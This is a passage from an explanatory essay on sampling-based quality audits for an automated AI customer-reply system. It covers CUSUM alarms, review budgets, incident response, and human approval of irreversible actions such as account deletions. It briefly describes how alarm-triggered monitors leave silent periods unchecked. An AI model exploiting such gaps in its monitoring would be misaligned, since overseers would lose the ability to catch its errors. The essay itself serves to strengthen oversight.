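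Switching rules can reduce checking while quality is still declining. With 200 random reviews a week, a CUSUM chart has about a 62% chance of giving no signal during the first ten weeks of the decline. If a company then cut its sample because ten weeks had passed without a signal, missed errors would already have nearly doubled.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, proves the general point for banks that approve or block payments automatically. Past audits alone cannot guarantee today's error rate, because two worlds with identical records can differ completely in the outcomes that nobody has seen yet. The bank has to add an assumption about how fast things can get worse. Deng's method allows automatic decisions only while

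(upper bound from past audits) + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ (highest acceptable error rate)

where L is the largest increase per week that the bank considers possible. Suppose the company will accept a rate of 1%, its past samples put the rate below 0.6%, and it sets L at 0.04 percentage points, which is about the speed of the decline in the running example. Once the average age of its evidence passes ten weeks, that evidence no longer justifies sending replies unread. The choice of L remains a judgement. If the company sets it too low, the true rate can exceed the limit without breaking any rule.

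In Deng's tests on three sets of financial data, sparse audits delayed automation, but very frequent ones eventually added to the workload. Software could handle 67% to 84% of decisions, but people still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, because the staff who handle the manual queue also audit automated decisions. The tests used simulated audits and did not allow for drift.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, describes the same problem for teams that make changes to AI products. A team releases a change without a live trial if it scores well enough on automatic tests, and runs trials only for doubtful changes. If high scores stop leading to better results for users, the remaining trials can look exactly as they did before. Schultzberg proposes also running trials on a random sample of the changes that would have skipped them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026)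 describes a similar problem with classifiers that detect harmful content. If a monitor triggers an audit only when its alarm goes off, nobody collects the labels that could confirm that nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent.

A good record can therefore justify a smaller sample, but it never justifies stopping random reviews altogether. The company should set a minimum number of random reviews per week that applies however good the results are, and managers shouldn't be able to suspend it in a busy month. One way to choose the minimum is to work out how long a serious decline would go unnoticed at that number of reviews.

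### A plan for 300 reviews a week

The company can afford to read 300 replies a week, which takes ten hours. One reasonable division is as follows.

| Type | Replies a week | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | Estimate the missed-error rate and feed the trend chart |
| Targeted | 80 | Look for errors where something has recently changed |
| Seeded | 20 | Measure how many errors the readers notice |

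Readers get all 300 mixed with the flagged replies in one unlabelled pile. Only the random replies count towards the chart. The seeded errors total 100 every five weeks, which is enough to show whether a reader catches about half of them or nearly all.

The chart is a CUSUM with an allowance of 1.5 errors a week and a threshold of 3. If readers notice every error, it performs like this after missed errors rise suddenly from 200 a week.

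| New weekly total | Average wait for an alarm | Extra wrong replies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no change) | 131 weeks (false alarm) | None |
| 300 | 24 weeks | 2,400 |
| 400 | 9.4 weeks | 1,900 |
| 700 | 2.9 weeks | 1,500 |

Small rises lead to more wrong replies before the alarm than large ones do, because they go undetected for much longer. Halving the random sample to 100 would save a little over three hours a week. If the company then plotted two weeks' results as one point, all the waits for detection would double. A jump to 700 would then take about six weeks to detect, and about 2,900 extra wrong replies would go out in that time. Choosing the minimum sample means weighing those wrong replies against the hours saved.

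In the slow decline of the running example, the chart has an even chance of raising an alarm by week 12 and about a 90% chance by week 18. The company can catch the decline sooner if it also treats two errors in the random sample as an alarm when they share a cause that staff have never recorded before. Two wrong returns periods have an even chance of appearing in the sample by week 6 and a 93% chance by week 10.

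Checking targeted replies can find the error even sooner. If the change in returns policy prompts someone to use all 80 targeted checks on returns and refunds, there is a 61% chance of finding a wrong returns period by week 2 and a 96% chance by week 4. By then, fewer than 200 customers have been given a wrong period, compared with about 1,500 by week 12. But this depends on someone telling the reviewers about the policy change, and the random sample is meant to catch the effects of changes that nobody mentions.

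The plan also needs rules for when to review more replies. Arthurs suggests more review after a change to the model or data, a new product, a spike in human corrections or complaints, or an unexpected difference between groups of customers. The company might read 400 random replies a week instead of 200 for the first month after any of these. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026), about systems that choose between several models, suggests auditing a newly launched model more often than an established one. It warns that uneven auditing can make groups of users appear to get different quality when they don't, so the company should compare error rates rather than the number of errors found.

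Every 13 weeks, auditors rebuild 100 cases in full, as in the deep audit described earlier. If 40 of these concern returns, an audit in week 13 has an 88% chance of finding the mistake. Four audits a year add about 130 hours of reading to the 520 hours that the weekly reviews take.

Even so, the plan would miss some declines. If a fault spoils 140 replies over two days and then disappears, there is only a 44% chance that the week's random sample will include any of them. A rise in errors confined to the Polish replies would barely move the chart. Readers working from an out-of-date list of policies could still miss the returns mistake.

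### When the alarm goes off

An alarm should start a procedure that the company has written beforehand, with a named person in charge.

The first step is to confirm the alarm. A second reader looks at the errors behind it, which takes minutes, and checks that the definition of an error hasn't changed and that no stricter reader has joined the team. The next step is to read more replies where the errors seem to be. At week 12, reading another 100 replies about returns would take just over three hours. Those replies would contain about five errors, compared with 0.4 before the decline, so reading them would show whether the decline is real much sooner than waiting for the next few weekly samples.

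Staff can limit the damage while they look for the cause. If the errors began soon after a model update or a new prompt, restoring the old version is often the quickest remedy. It also tests the diagnosis, because the errors should stop if the change caused them. The returns mistake arose because the policy changed while the system stayed the same, so the company has no old version to restore. It can instead use the auditors' temporary rule, which stops every reply that mentions a 30-day return.

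The company also needs to check replies it has already sent. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, requires that after finding a critical defect in a sample, inspectors examine everything made since the last sound item. That rule suits a machine that spoils everything once it breaks, but it would be too lenient here. Even at week 12, about 95% of replies about returns are correct, so one correct reply doesn't show that the fault hadn't started. The company should instead check back to the date of the cause. For the returns mistake, a text search of the log would find the 1,500 or so wrong promises almost at once. For an error without a telltale phrase, staff could read 100 replies from each of several earlier weeks to work out when it started.

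The flagging rule may also need repair, which takes newly labelled examples. *Regime-Conditional Verification* tested automatic repair in 100 episodes of drift. With up to four attempts and 300 new labels for each, repair succeeded in 79 episodes. Even with as many labels as the data could supply, it succeeded in only 87. Four attempts would require 1,200 labels, which would take 40 hours at two minutes a reply. A company that has planned for only ten hours of reading a week will be tempted to explain the alarm away, so it should set aside the extra hours in advance.

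If the repair fails, the switching rules offer a sensible last step. After a set number of bad results under tightened checking, the company stops sending that type of reply automatically until it has fixed the cause.

### Errors too rare to sample

No practical sample size can protect against an error that is very rare and very serious. Suppose one approved reply in a million does grave harm, for instance by deleting a customer's account and all its data. At 49,000 replies a week, this happens about once every 20 weeks. The 200 random reviews have a 0.4% chance of including the bad reply that week, and the data will already be gone by the time anyone reads it.

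Sampling also cannot show that the risk is acceptably low. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about three million replies without finding one such error to have evidence that the rate is below one in a million. That is more than the company produces in a year, and reading it would take 100,000 hours. The Department of Defense's standard states that its sampling plans are unsuitable where defects number only a few per million. ASTM lets the authority in charge require inspection of every unit for critical defects, which are those likely to endanger people or disable a major piece of equipment.

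Actions that nobody can undo therefore need a person's approval before they take effect. The type of action should trigger the approval, such as any account deletion or any refund above $500. The existing flagging rule stops replies that look wrong, so it would miss a harmful deletion that looks normal. A rule that stops all deletions would catch it, as long as the software identifies deletions from the command it is about to carry out and not from the wording of the reply. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* treats hard safety rules similarly. They remove forbidden actions before the system weighs cost against quality, so no saving can justify a forbidden action.

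If 50 replies a week involve such actions and each takes five minutes to check, approval takes about four hours a week. Approvers will overlook some errors, especially if nearly every request is fine. Where possible, the company should also make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted accounts for 30 days, so that staff can undo mistakes they find later through sampling or customer complaints.
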